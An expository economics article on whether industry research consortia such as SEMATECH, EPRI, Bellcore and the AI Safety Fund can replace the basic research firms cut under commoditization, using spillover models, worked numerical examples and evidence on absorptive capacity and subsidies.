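# Industry research consortia as a substitute for single-firm basic research

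## What basic research, commoditization and research consortia are

A research consortium is a body through which several firms, often competitors, pay for research and share its results. American chip makers, computer makers, telephone companies and energy utilities set up several large ones between 1972 and 1987. AI developers added a small one in 2023, the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced AI systems. When competition erodes a company's profits, the company often makes long-term research one of its first cuts. A consortium might keep that research going by spreading the cost over many firms. Whether this works depends on why firms cut the research and what kind of research they cut.

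Basic research is the most exposed to such cuts. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the handbook rich countries use for their research statistics, defines it as work to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Eurostat's *Glossary:Basic research* (2021) adds that the results bring no direct or immediate commercial benefit.

In practice the line is blurrier. The economist Richard Nelson once thought basic researchers were more or less indifferent to use. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalled that he dropped this idea after studying the origins of the transistor. He wrote that a good part of what scientists call basic research starts from puzzles about how a technology works or from unsolved practical problems. Such research is common in oncology and materials science. Basic research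 here therefore means research aimed at general understanding, with no specific product in view and an uncertain, distant payoff, even if a practical problem motivates it.

Firms do a minority of basic research, though not a trivial share. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) puts the private share at almost 15% in France and cites an estimate of around 22% for the United States in 1993–1997.

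### Why a single firm under-invests

Suppose ten bakeries in a town lose loaves in damp weather and no baker knows why the dough fails. A study of the yeast would cost $10,000 and have an even chance of finding the answer, which would save each bakery $3,000. On average, the study would save the ten bakeries $15,000 in total, which is more than it costs, but it would save each one only $1,500, so no baker will pay for it alone. If one did, the others would soon learn the answer from an assistant who left.

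A spillover is the benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Appropriability is the degree to which a firm can keep the gains from its own research, and in the bakers' case it is low. The nine bakers who wait for a tenth to pay are free riding. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), spillovers raise the return that society earns on research without raising the return to the firm that paid. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) cites estimates for 1981 in which the social return was roughly double the private return in chemicals and in nonelectrical machinery, and about ten times as high in scientific instruments.

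Nelson's article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) explains why the problem is worst for basic research. A successful project is often useful in many fields, but a firm can exploit only the discoveries near its own business. A company with a broad range of products should therefore be more willing to pay for basic research. Nelson's example was the chemical company Du Pont. It let its chemist Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical aim, reasoning that almost any chemical breakthrough would be of some value to the company, and his work led to nylon.

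Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) found support for his view in 13,708 yearly observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006. Firms with a wider range of activities devoted a larger share of their research to basic research. The paper also estimated that firms don't take into account 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries. That figure comes from fitting a model of the whole economy, and an earlier version of the paper estimated 89%, so the exact share is much less certain than the finding that firms leave some of these spillovers out.

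Nelson's other theme was uncertainty, which he thought increased steadily from applied to basic research. According to Albuquerque's (2008) *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the article, Nelson argued that a firm may see great demand for an invention and still be right not to pursue it, because the expected costs exceed the expected revenue given the current state of science.

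Three years later, Arrow (1962) gave the general theory in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He identified three causes of under-investment: risk, limited appropriability and what he called increasing returns in use.

Risk matters because a firm cannot insure itself against failed research. A policy that paid out on failure would weaken the firm's effort to succeed. The closest substitute in private enterprise is a large corporation that runs many projects, each small relative to its net revenue, so that the successes cover the failures. Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

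Appropriability is low because information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who reads about the result and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, as is anyone who builds on that inventor's findings. No patent law could make all of them pay the original discoverer. The problem is greatest for basic research, because its output is used only as an input to other research.

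Increasing returns in use arise because a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a hundred do. Any price above the cost of passing it on turns some users away. A firm could keep its basic findings secret and be the only one to profit from them, but research elsewhere would then slow down. Arrow concluded that private enterprise would under-invest in research, and that the underinvestment would be greater for more basic research.

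Nelson had assumed in this argument that the law does not allow patents on discoveries about nature. He later admitted that he was wrong, since companies had by then obtained patents on isolated genes and purified proteins, but he still thought such patents were bad for science. Appropriability varies with the field and the law, and so do a firm's reasons for avoiding basic research.

Both economists mentioned joint funding as a remedy. Nelson suggested that firms might cooperate to share basic research, though he thought universities were the natural place for it. Arrow wanted government or other non-profit bodies to fund most research, but at the end of his paper he briefly supported research institutes funded by industries.

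### Two ways commoditization can cut research

Commoditization occurs when rival products become interchangeable, so firms compete on price and their profits shrink. The usual sign is a falling margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying the costs of supplying the product. Commoditization can reduce research in two ways.

One route is faster copying. If rivals can match an improvement in weeks instead of years, the firm that paid for it has little time to profit. Katz and Ordover point out that spillovers to direct competitors do extra damage because they strengthen firms competing for the same customers. A firm that expects to use its rivals' findings also loses less by doing no research of its own. However, Katz and Ordover credit the economist Richard Levin with the point that outside findings can make a firm's own research more productive, so heavy spillovers do not always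 reduce what firms spend on research.

The other route is through lower margins, which leave a firm with less to spend on research and less to gain from it. The firm has less to spend because outside investors do not fully take over the risks of a business, a point Arrow supported by noting how much industry relied on internal finance. Arrow also described the large firm as its own insurer, since it can spread risk across many small projects. Falling net revenue weakens that protection. If net revenue falls by three quarters, a project that cost 2% of it now costs 8% and becomes a serious risk. The firm has less to gain because a discovery that increases sales earns little if each sale earns little.

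Yet Arrow also proved a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Leaving aside the difficulty of appropriation, he showed that a cost-saving invention is worth more in a competitive industry than under a monopoly. For example, an invention might lower the cost of a unit from $60 to $50 in a market where buyers want 100 minus *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. Competitive firms sell at cost, so before the invention they sell 40 units at $60. An inventor can charge them a royalty equal to the whole saving, $10 a unit, and collect $400. A monopolist would make $400 before the invention by selling 20 units at $80. With the invention, it would make $625 by selling 25 units at $75, a gain of only $225. The monopolist gains less because it sells fewer units and was already making a profit that the invention partly replaces.

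Thin margins do not destroy the incentive to invent as long as the inventor can collect a royalty, but royalties are hardest to collect on basic research. The argument that commoditization harms basic research therefore depends more on firms' difficulty in capturing its returns, and on their reliance on their own earnings to fund it, than on low profits as such.

The arguments that copying and thin margins discourage firms from doing basic research are both deduced from incentives, and the two effects are hard to separate in the history of company laboratories. The National Academies reported in 2003 that many of the large industrial laboratories behind advances such as the transistor had disappeared or substantially changed their research strategies, but a closure alone does not show whether copying, thin margins or something else caused it.

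If copying is the problem, firms can form a consortium and agree to pay before the research starts, so that the would-be copiers help fund it. Each of the ten bakers puts in $1,000 for an expected gain of $1,500. If thin margins are the problem, a consortium still divides the cost and avoids duplicate studies, but the members have to fund it from earnings that are shrinking for all of them. Price competition may also pass much of the $3,000 saving on to the bakers' customers. Katz and Ordover warn that cooperation can even reduce research, because firms that decide together have a reason to do less of it when one firm's advance mainly takes business from the others.

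### Three forms of consortium

In ordinary licensing, a firm sells results it already has, whereas the members of a consortium agree to share results that do not yet exist. Such agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems, which the US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 eased. Under the act, courts may not treat a joint research venture as automatically illegal, and firms that notify the authorities of the venture no longer risk triple damages.

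Consortia differ most visibly in who does the research. Some run a central laboratory with its own staff. SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") began this way, as did the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) and Bell Communications Research (Bellcore). Others, such as the Electric Power Research Institute and the Gas Research Institute, have staff who plan a research program and contract the work out to laboratories, engineering firms and universities. Still others are funds that make grants to outside researchers. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) does this for university research on chips, and the AI Safety Fund does it for research on AI risks.

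| Consortium | Founded | Payers at the start | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Power Research Institute | 1972 | Electric utilities | Manager |
| Gas Research Institute | 1976 | Gas customers, through a charge on pipeline gas | Manager |
| SRC | 1982 | Chip makers and other electronics firms | Fund |
| MCC | 1982 | Computer and chip companies | Central laboratory |
| Bellcore | 1984 | Seven regional telephone companies | Central laboratory |
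| SEMATECH | 1987 | Chip makers and the US Defense Department | Central laboratory |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | AI developers and philanthropic donors | Fund |

A consortium's form affects what its members need in order to benefit. A company can send engineers to a central laboratory, and they bring back what they learn. Grants to universities mostly produce papers and graduates, and a company needs researchers of its own to make use of either. Economists call the ability to use outside research absorptive capacity. A firm builds it largely by doing research itself, so a firm that relies on a consortium in place of its own research may struggle to use the results.

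Few of these bodies arose simply because margins fell. Bellcore came out of the breakup of the American telephone monopoly, and the electric utilities were regulated monopolies when they founded their institute. According to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), SEMATECH followed a warning that American chip makers were losing ground to Japan and that national security was at stake. The records of these bodies are still evidence about joint funding, but they are not seven tests of the same solution to the same problem.

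A consortium can also succeed on its own terms without replacing a company's basic research. By the time Flamm wrote, SEMATECH bore little resemblance to an industrial research laboratory. It mainly coordinated suppliers, helped set standards and led the industry's "roadmap", a shared timetable for the technologies that each new generation of chips would need. Flamm credits that coordination, along with stiffer worldwide competition, with helping to shorten the time between generations from three years to two. This was valuable to chip makers, but it differed from the open-ended physics that a company laboratory might once have done.

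### What would count as replacement

To say that a consortium has replaced lost company research, one needs to know how much research the consortium does, what kind, and how long the research lasts.

A consortium maintains the amount of research if firms can draw on as much as before, even if they spend less. If ten bakeries were each paying $2,000 for the same experiment, they could share one $2,000 experiment and get the same knowledge for a tenth of the money. The right measure is therefore effective research, which is a firm's own research plus the useful part of shared research. By that measure, a consortium can make up for a cut much larger than its own budget if the firms had been duplicating one another's work. Sharing saves much less if each firm had been studying something different.

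Consortium research is the same kind as the research it replaces if it is as general and as long-term. High total spending can hide a shortage of basic research. The semiconductor industry spent 14% of its sales on research and development in 2000, a high share, yet the National Academies found that industry in general was less inclined to fund basic research than product development. In a model by Akcigit and colleagues, total market investment in research is nearly right, but too much goes to applied research and too little to basic research. A consortium that restored the total with short-term projects would not reduce that shortage.

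Endurance is whether the funding lasts when profits fall. Voluntary dues are easy to cancel, and members under financial pressure will consider cutting them just as they consider cutting their own laboratories. Some consortia have had steadier or broader support from levies or matching funds. A levy is a charge that all firms or customers in an industry must pay, so a firm can't escape it by leaving the consortium. Matching funds are public money paid in proportion to what firms contribute. They increase the research that each private dollar supports, but they shrink if members leave and contributions fall.

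## The case that pooled funding can replace lost company research

If pooling alone makes the research worth paying for, as it did for the bakers' yeast study, a consortium may not need a levy or matching funds. Members split the cost and consider the gains to all members when they choose what to fund.

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, modelled firms that agree to share the costs and results of a project before they start it. In the model, industry-wide agreements tended to benefit society when the members competed only weakly in selling their products, when research leaked between them anyway, when they could share findings thoroughly, and when the research was basic. A commoditized industry fits these conditions well, except that its firms compete strongly.

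The rule for sharing costs matters as much as the sharing of results. In the model described in the course notes *Katz (1986)* (2016), each member pays a fraction of every dollar it spends on research and the other members pay the rest. Firms can end up doing more research if they share costs but learn no more from one another than before. They do less if they learn more from one another without sharing costs. Katz found the same problem with royalty-free cross-licensing, in which firms let each other use their results for free. This makes research spending more effective but lowers the amount of innovation, because the firms don't share costs. When members share findings completely, the best fraction for the group is one divided by the number of members, so the baker who runs the $10,000 study would pay $1,000 of it.

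Pooling also helps with risk and finance, which matter more as margins shrink. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, argues that lenders ration credit for research, so firms that combine their own money can run larger projects than any could finance alone. They may also take on more daring projects because they share the risk. This partly restores the self-insurance that Arrow saw in large corporations. If four firms have each lost three quarters of their net revenue, splitting a project four ways takes the same share of each firm's revenue as funding it alone did before.

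### The d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, turned the argument about spillovers into a model that one can solve by hand. Much of the later theory builds on it.

Two firms sell the same product. If together they produce a quantity *Q*, the price is *a* − *Q*. Without research, each unit costs *c* to make. A firm that does an amount *x* of research, while its rival does *y*, can make a unit for

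c − x − βy

where β is the spillover rate. At β = 0 the firm learns nothing from its rival, and at β = 1 the rival's research helps it as much as its own. Research costs γx²/2, so doubling the amount quadruples the bill, and a higher γ makes all research more expensive. The firms choose their research first. Then, knowing each other's costs, they choose how much to produce, and they always compete at this stage.

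To solve the model, one starts with production. Each firm's most profitable output is

[(a − c) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 3

and its profit is the square of that output, minus the cost of its research. The term to watch is (2β − 1)y, the effect of the rival's research. That research lowers the firm's own unit cost by βy, which helps it, and lowers the rival's unit cost by *y*, which hurts it. A firm's output in this market responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the help and the harm cancel when β is exactly 1/2. Above 1/2, each firm is better off when the other does more research. Below 1/2, it is worse off.

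Firms that decide alone ignore this effect on each other. Each one picks the research that maximizes its own profit, taking the rival's research as given, and both end up doing

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that decide jointly maximize the sum of their profits. Each now adds the effect on its partner, 2β − 1, to the effect on itself, 2 − β, which makes 1 + β in total. Both then do

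x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

Joint decisions raise research only when the spillover rate β is above 1/2, because only then is 1 + β larger than 2 − β. When β is below 1/2, a firm's research mostly takes business from its partner, so the two agree to do less of it.

Commoditization gives some reason to expect large spillovers. In an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that generic research leaks more than applied development, and that a standardized product makes it easier to incorporate other firms' findings. They expected these effects but did not measure them. If they are right, copying pushes an industry towards the conditions in which joint funding works best, while also discouraging firms from paying for research alone.

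### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Let *a* − *c* be 10 and γ be 2, so that an amount *x* of research costs *x*². In the last two rows of the table, *a* − *c* is 5 instead.

| How firms decide | β | *a* − *c* | Research per firm | Spending per firm | Cut in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.2 | 10 | 2.63 | 6.93 | 3.16 |
| Jointly | 0.2 | 10 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 1.90 |
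| Alone | 0.8 | 10 | 1.75 | 3.08 | 3.16 |
| Jointly | 0.8 | 10 | 3.13 | 9.77 | 5.63 |
| Alone | 0.8 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Jointly | 0.8 | 5 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 2.81 |

If easier copying raises β from 0.2 to 0.8, firms that decide alone cut their research from 2.63 to 1.75 and their research spending by more than half. If they then decide jointly, research rises to 3.13, above its original level. They need no subsidy to do so, because deciding jointly raises each firm's profit after paying for research from 16.2 to 17.4.

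However, firms can spend less on research without losing knowledge. Effective research here is the cut in unit cost that each firm enjoys, (1 + β)x. For firms that decide alone, it is 3.16 at both spillover rates, an exact match because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 1/2. At the higher rate, each firm does less research but picks up more from the other, so budgets fall sharply while the firms can draw on as much research as before. In this case the joint agreement adds to what firms know rather than restoring lost knowledge.

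When the firms in this model decide alone, easier copying raises profit from 12.3 to 16.2 per firm, because each firm spends less on research and its production costs stay the same. The model can therefore represent thin margins only through *a* − *c*, the gap between the most that any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit before research. Research, output and profit per unit are all proportional to this gap.

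On these numbers, joint decisions can make up for easy copying but not for a severe loss of margin. If *a* − *c* halves while β stays at 0.8, joint research falls to 1.56. Firms deciding alone did 1.75 before *a* − *c* fell, and 2.63 before copying became easy. The agreement is still worth having, since firms deciding alone in the poorer market would do only 0.88, but it no longer replaces the research they lost. Joint research at β = 0.8 drops below the original 2.63 once *a* − *c* has fallen by about 16%. Effective research drops below its original level only when *a* − *c* has fallen by about 44%.

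Firms could protect their margins by also agreeing on how much to produce. In the example with β = 0.8 and *a* − *c* = 10, they would do even more research, 3.78 each, because they would keep more of the gains from it. But their total output would be 8.4 units, compared with 10.4 when they cooperate on research alone and 8.8 when they do not cooperate at all. Buyers would pay for the extra research through higher prices. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also found that even this amount of research is less than would be best for society.

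### Why the funding rule matters

The firms in this model coordinate their spending, but cooperation does not increase what they learn from each other. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) treats spending and learning separately, so firms can agree on how much each will spend, agree to share all their findings, or do both.

Goeree and Hinloopen solved a two-firm version in *Cooperation in the Classroom* (2005). In it, a firm's unit cost falls by the square root of the research money it can draw on, which is its own spending plus β times its rival's. The table gives the cut in unit cost implied by their formulas.

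| | Each firm chooses its own spending | The firms agree on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Findings leak at rate β | (*a* − *c*)(2 − β)/(7 + β) | (*a* − *c*)(1 + β)/(8 − β) |
| Firms share all findings | (*a* − *c*)/8 | 2(*a* − *c*)/7 |

Among firms that share everything, those that agree on their contributions get the largest cut, 2/7 of *a* − *c*, and those that choose their own contributions get the smallest, 1/8. For any value of β, the cut for firms that do not share everything lies between these two values or equals one of them. A joint venture with voluntary contributions therefore produces less effective research than no cooperation at all.

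The voluntary venture does so badly because a contribution lowers both firms' costs equally, so it gives the contributor no advantage over its rival. Each firm also benefits from the other's contribution whether it pays or not. With *a* − *c* at 10, each firm contributes 0.78. If both sign a binding agreement, each contributes 4.08, more than five times as much. Two firms that kept all their findings secret would each spend 8.16, twice as much as the members of the agreed venture, to get the same cut in costs.

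The Kamien–Muller–Zang version also provides a check on the worked example. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, compared the two models and argued that the validity of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's is doubtful when spillovers are large, because it builds in increasing returns to joint research. The example has this fault. At β = 0.8, two firms that spend 9.77 each cut their unit costs by 5.63, but a single laboratory with the combined budget of 19.53 would cut them by only 4.42. The single laboratory should do at least as well as the two firms, because it spends the same amount and shares everything it finds.

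With the same *a* − *c* of 10 and the same cost of research, the Kamien–Muller–Zang formulas give a more modest result. When β rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the cut in unit cost for firms that decide alone falls from 2.50 to 1.54, so this time easier copying does reduce useful knowledge. Joint decisions bring the cut back to exactly 2.50, and full sharing raises it to 2.86. If *a* − *c* then halves, even joint decisions with full sharing achieve only 1.43. In both models, joint decisions can make up for easier copying but not for a halved *a* − *c*. The large surplus in the worked example, however, comes partly from a quirk of the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model.

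Goeree and Hinloopen also tested the funding rules in games where pairs of players acted as competing sellers, first investing in research and then choosing how much to sell. At a summer school attended mostly by Dutch government officials, players who shared all the benefits of research invested significantly more when they could agree on their contributions than when each chose alone. The amounts invested did not always match the theory, either at the summer school or in Goeree and Hinloopen's university classes, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They also cite a laboratory study by Suetens (2005), which found that coordination lowered investment when no research leaked to competitors and raised it when all of it did, as the models predict.

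The classroom agreements were binding by design. Each pair agreed on their investments and handed in their decision sheets before separating, so neither player could promise one amount and invest another. A real consortium comes close to this if members commit to fixed dues for several years, but it is closer to the voluntary case if they can cut their dues each year or withhold their best findings.

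Actual consortia combine shared and private research. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang note that SEMATECH's members committed money to common projects while each ran other research in-house and tried to keep it from the others. Theory therefore could not settle whether SEMATECH increased effective research, and Flamm and Wang's estimates of its effect on members' spending were too imprecise to settle much either.

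### Could pooled research revive company research?

In the models so far, a dollar of shared research substitutes for a dollar of a firm's own. If the two kinds of research depend on each other, a consortium could do more than replace lost company research.

Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must each complete the same preliminary projects before either can start a project of its own. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, each company's own project costs $30 million, and the result brings that company $80 million. A company that did everything alone would lose $10 million, so it does nothing. If the two share the preliminary work, each pays $30 million for it and $30 million for its own project, and makes $20 million. The consortium then allows two company projects that would not otherwise have started. This could happen even if no findings leaked between the companies.

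Basic research often has this preliminary role. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both pooled and private research, and finds that the two reinforce each other. With two competing firms, pooled research makes up between 20% and 80% of their total research, and the share rises with spillovers. This implies that a firm that closed its own laboratory because it had joined a consortium would lose some of the consortium's potential benefits. The result is theoretical, and Flamm and Wang knew of no evidence on whether SEMATECH's projects replaced its members' research or complemented it.

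### When rivals agree to do less

Commoditization strengthens the case for pooling by making findings easier to copy, but weakens it by making the members closer rivals.

Katz and Ordover examined this tension in a model of a patent race, in which firms compete to make a discovery first. When patents and secrecy protect findings well, competitors that decide on research jointly tend to do less of it, since one firm's success mainly harms the others. When protection is weak, the other firms share in the success, and joint decisions tend to increase research. But at any given level of protection, closer competitors have more reason to cut research, because price competition passes most of the benefit of lower costs to customers. In the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model, customers already receive two thirds of any cost reduction that both firms make.

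The difficulty is smaller when the members sell different things. If their markets are unrelated, one member's progress takes no customers from another. In Katz's model, cooperation then makes research more efficient whenever it improves the sharing of findings. A consortium of firms from several industries could also offer the breadth that Nelson valued in diversified companies. A consortium whose members all sell nearly the same product depends more heavily on large spillovers.

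### What the models leave out

The models of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin and of Kamien, Muller and Zang both assume that every firm in the industry takes part. In practice some firms stay out and free ride on research that leaks out, which gives members a reason to leave. Katz's model lets firms choose whether to join, but its predictions are firmer for industry-wide agreements than for partial ones.

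The firms in these models are also identical, so they gain equally from an agreement. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* (Atallah, 2005) relaxes this assumption and finds that a firm with a low spillover rate may prefer to compete when its rival's rate is high. Such a firm reveals little and already learns a lot from its rival without an agreement. If it also does the best research and stays out, the consortium loses the findings its members most want.

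The models also leave out subsidies, though Flamm and Wang point out that matching funds in a joint venture could amount to a β above 1. SEMATECH had federal support for its first eight years, so we can't tell from its early record what its members would have funded without that support. The models also assume that each firm already has the capacity to absorb outside research.

The largest gap in the three models is the kind of research they cover. In all three, research only lowers production costs, and a given amount of research lowers them by a known amount. Katz bases his conclusion that agreements suit basic research on its high spillovers, and his model leaves out its uncertainty and delay. None of the models directly covers research that leads to a new product or makes an existing one safer. Firms in the models also choose their research only once and then sell their products, so the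 models can show that pooling restores the amount of research, but not whether members would keep paying through several bad years for results that might never come.

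## The case that it cannot, and the case that it needs compulsion or public money

In the models that support pooling, firms join, pay what they promised and can use what the consortium finds. Skeptics doubt all three assumptions. They expect firms to free ride and rivals to agree only on research that threatens none of them. They think sponsors under pressure will demand quick results and pay for them from shrinking profits. They also doubt that a firm without its own laboratory could use the results. Other economists accept much of this but argue that a consortium can still work if the law compels firms to pay or the government adds matching funds.

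### Free riders and rivals

A consortium has to decide who may use its results. *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (Romer 1993) pointed out that a research joint venture cannot both stop free riding and give its results away. A firm gains little by paying for results that everyone can have, but if only members can have them, the research does less good than it might. SEMATECH mixed the two approaches by giving members some advantages over outsiders while the federal government paid half the cost.

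Yet many firms pool research without compulsion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* counts 575 research joint ventures that American firms formed from 1985 to 1994. After writing his paper, Romer learned of CableLabs, a research body to which cable television operators voluntarily paid 2 cents per subscriber per month. Its members served 85% of American subscribers. Romer took this as a sign that firms wanted joint research more than skeptics had realized.

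These examples support a narrower claim than the one at issue. *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) reports that most of the 575 ventures worked on production processes and that collaboration between firms made up less than 2% of industrial research. Cable operators mostly served separate territories, so they posed little competitive threat to one another. Linda Cohen, who discussed Romer's paper when he presented it, argued that voluntary agreements tend to break down under competition and work well only in regulated or monopolistic industries and, for special reasons, in farming. Her example was Southern California Edison, a large and innovative utility that left the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) because it no longer wanted to share technology.

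Firms that do join may hold back their best work. Williamson suggests in *How Do Research Joint Ventures Exploit Government R&D Programs* that some firms take part only if they can withhold important knowledge or contribute knowledge that is unlikely to leak.

However, some work helps every member without changing which of them is ahead. Romer's example was the drug industry, which persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration to raise its fees so it could hire more evaluators and decide on new drugs faster. Basic research seems well suited to such cooperation because it is far from any product. If rivalry were the only obstacle, consortia should tend towards basic research.

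### Impatient sponsors and shrinking dues

In practice, consortia have often moved away from basic research. A presidential advisory panel on energy research reported in 1997 that consortia had partly overcome free riding, but that even in consortia industry tends to avoid basic research, and much applied research, in favor of shorter-term product development (*Role of R&D and the Changing R&D Paradigm*, Belfer Center). Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, cite a similar finding by the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg: ventures that set out to do basic research came under growing pressure to pursue short-term aims.

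Impatience is only one possible cause. EPRI favored applied research from the start, when its members were still regulated monopolies. *Research Support for the Power Industry* (Morgan and Tierney, 1998) attributes this partly to demands for rapid results, but also to the industry's weak research tradition and the influence of practical engineers. Another explanation, from Cohen and Levinthal, is that ventures gravitate towards results that members can use cheaply. More patient sponsors would not solve that problem.

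Commoditization also shrinks the profits from which all members pay their dues. Suppose a chip maker sells $100 million of chips that cost $85 million to supply, and pays dues of 1% of sales. If the price drops by 10%, its profit before dues falls from $15 million to $5 million. Its dues fall only from $1 million to $900,000, so the consortium loses little income as long as nobody leaves. But the dues are now 18% of the firm's profit, up from less than 7%, which makes leaving more tempting.

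A supporter of pooling can answer that dues are a poor place to save money. If ten equal members each pay $900,000, a firm that leaves gives up access to $9 million of research. If it made the same cut to its own laboratory, it would lose only $900,000 of research. This answer assumes that a firm loses access when it leaves, so it is weaker for basic research, since researchers usually publish their results.

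### Why shared research needs in-house research

If a bakery closes its test kitchen because it has joined a consortium, it may have nobody left who can tell whether the consortium's findings on yeast chemistry apply to its own dough.

Such a bakery lacks absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside research. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this ability depends largely on what a firm already knows. As evidence that learning builds on earlier learning, they cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming.

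A firm cannot easily buy this capacity. New hires and consultants may know the science, but they need time to learn the firm's equipment, routines and problems. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs similarly justified keeping the laboratory inside AT&T on the grounds that its researchers had to understand both the latest technology and the telephone system's problems.

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, treated research as having two purposes, to make discoveries and to learn from others. The models that favor pooling take a firm's ability to use its rivals' research for granted, but Cohen and Levinthal made it depend on the firm's own work. In simplified notation, a firm's new knowledge is

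x + s(βy + T)

where *x* is its own research, *y* is its rivals' research and β is the spillover rate. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities. The new term is *s*, the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can use. It rises as the firm does more research of its own, and when the knowledge is hard to learn, it depends more heavily on that research.

A consortium's findings would also count as outside knowledge. Suppose a consortium offers 100 units of research, and a firm that does 10 units itself can use half of them. The firm's effective research is 60 units, 10 of its own and 50 from the consortium. If the firm cuts its own research to 2 units and can then use only a tenth of the consortium's work, its effective research drops to 12 units. Cutting 8 units of its own research has reduced its effective research by 48.

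In-house and pooled research therefore complement each other, as they do in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*. Spillovers from a firm's research still help its rivals, but spillovers from the rivals give the firm a reason to do research of its own, so that it can use their findings. When learning is hard enough, spillovers can increase research instead of reducing it.

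Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using spending data from 1975 to 1977. They also used a survey in which research managers rated how much various sciences and outside sources contributed to progress in their industry. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to use. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to use than applied science because it is less closely directed at a firm's needs.

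The results mostly fit. Research spending as a percentage of sales rose more with the relevance of basic science than with that of applied science. It also rose more with the importance of knowledge from universities and government laboratories than with that of knowledge from equipment suppliers. In chemicals and electrical equipment, the percentage was higher where findings leaked more easily, although this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods.

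This evidence is indirect, because Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how hard learning was and did not study what happened to firms that joined consortia. But if they are right, the kind of pooled research a firm is least likely to fund alone is also the kind that requires the most research of its own to use. They also suggest that some firms do basic research mainly to gain the background to respond quickly to others' advances. A firm whose own researchers have left can get findings from a consortium, but not that background.

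The damage may also be hard to reverse. Cohen and Levinthal call it "lockout" when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never catches up. The firm fails to notice signs that the field has become valuable, and if it does notice, it has to pay more to rebuild its expertise. So a consortium might seem to replace a closed laboratory for a few years, while the firm still employs people who can understand the consortium's reports.

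Firms do not always need a laboratory to use research results, however. Manufacturing experience also builds absorptive capacity, and Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation built into a machine to spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users. A consortium that develops better machines can therefore help firms that do little research. This is a good defense of consortia, but it favors applied work. In fast-moving fields, Cohen and Levinthal advised firms to treat participation as only part of the cost and to invest in their own ability to use the results.

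### What a subsidy buys

Public money could make up for missing members and thin margins. Suppose only five of the ten bakers will join the $10,000 yeast study. Each would have to pay $2,000 for an expected gain of $1,500, so they drop the idea. If the town matches their contributions, each pays $1,000 and the study goes ahead. The five who stayed out still get the results free, but their absence no longer prevents the research.

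Cohen and Noll doubted that actual subsidies would buy this kind of widely useful research. They estimated that the US government spent at least $3 billion in fiscal 1994 on various subsidies to private research consortia. The declared aim was to help American industry compete with foreign firms. Open publication would have helped those foreign firms too, so the programs let participants own many of the results. Companies usually had to pay part of the cost, often half, and strongly influenced which projects were chosen. Those rules gave firms good reason to propose research whose gains they could keep.

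One of Cohen and Noll's examples began with a discovery at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a federal laboratory, about what triggers tendon cells to grow. Turning it into a commercial product was expected to cost $1.8 million. The Department of Energy would pay a quarter of that, and the biotechnology company Amgen would own the product. The public may benefit from such a product, but the project is not the kind of research that firms neglect because nobody can own the results. They predicted that the new policy, even if it succeeded, would significantly reduce fundamental, long-term research.

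Requiring open results creates the opposite problem. In her comments on Romer's paper, Linda Cohen used SEMATECH to argue that public involvement forces a consortium to share its results more widely, so firms can opt out and still benefit. Fewer firms then have a reason to contribute, but if members own the results, the public subsidy may pay for research they would have done anyway.

Subsidies can also favor some firms over others. Smaller chip makers such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that SEMATECH's fees and agenda served large firms. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in chip sales would therefore have paid 2%, and one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. The members' board chose the projects, and members could get new SEMATECH-funded equipment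 six to nine months before other firms.

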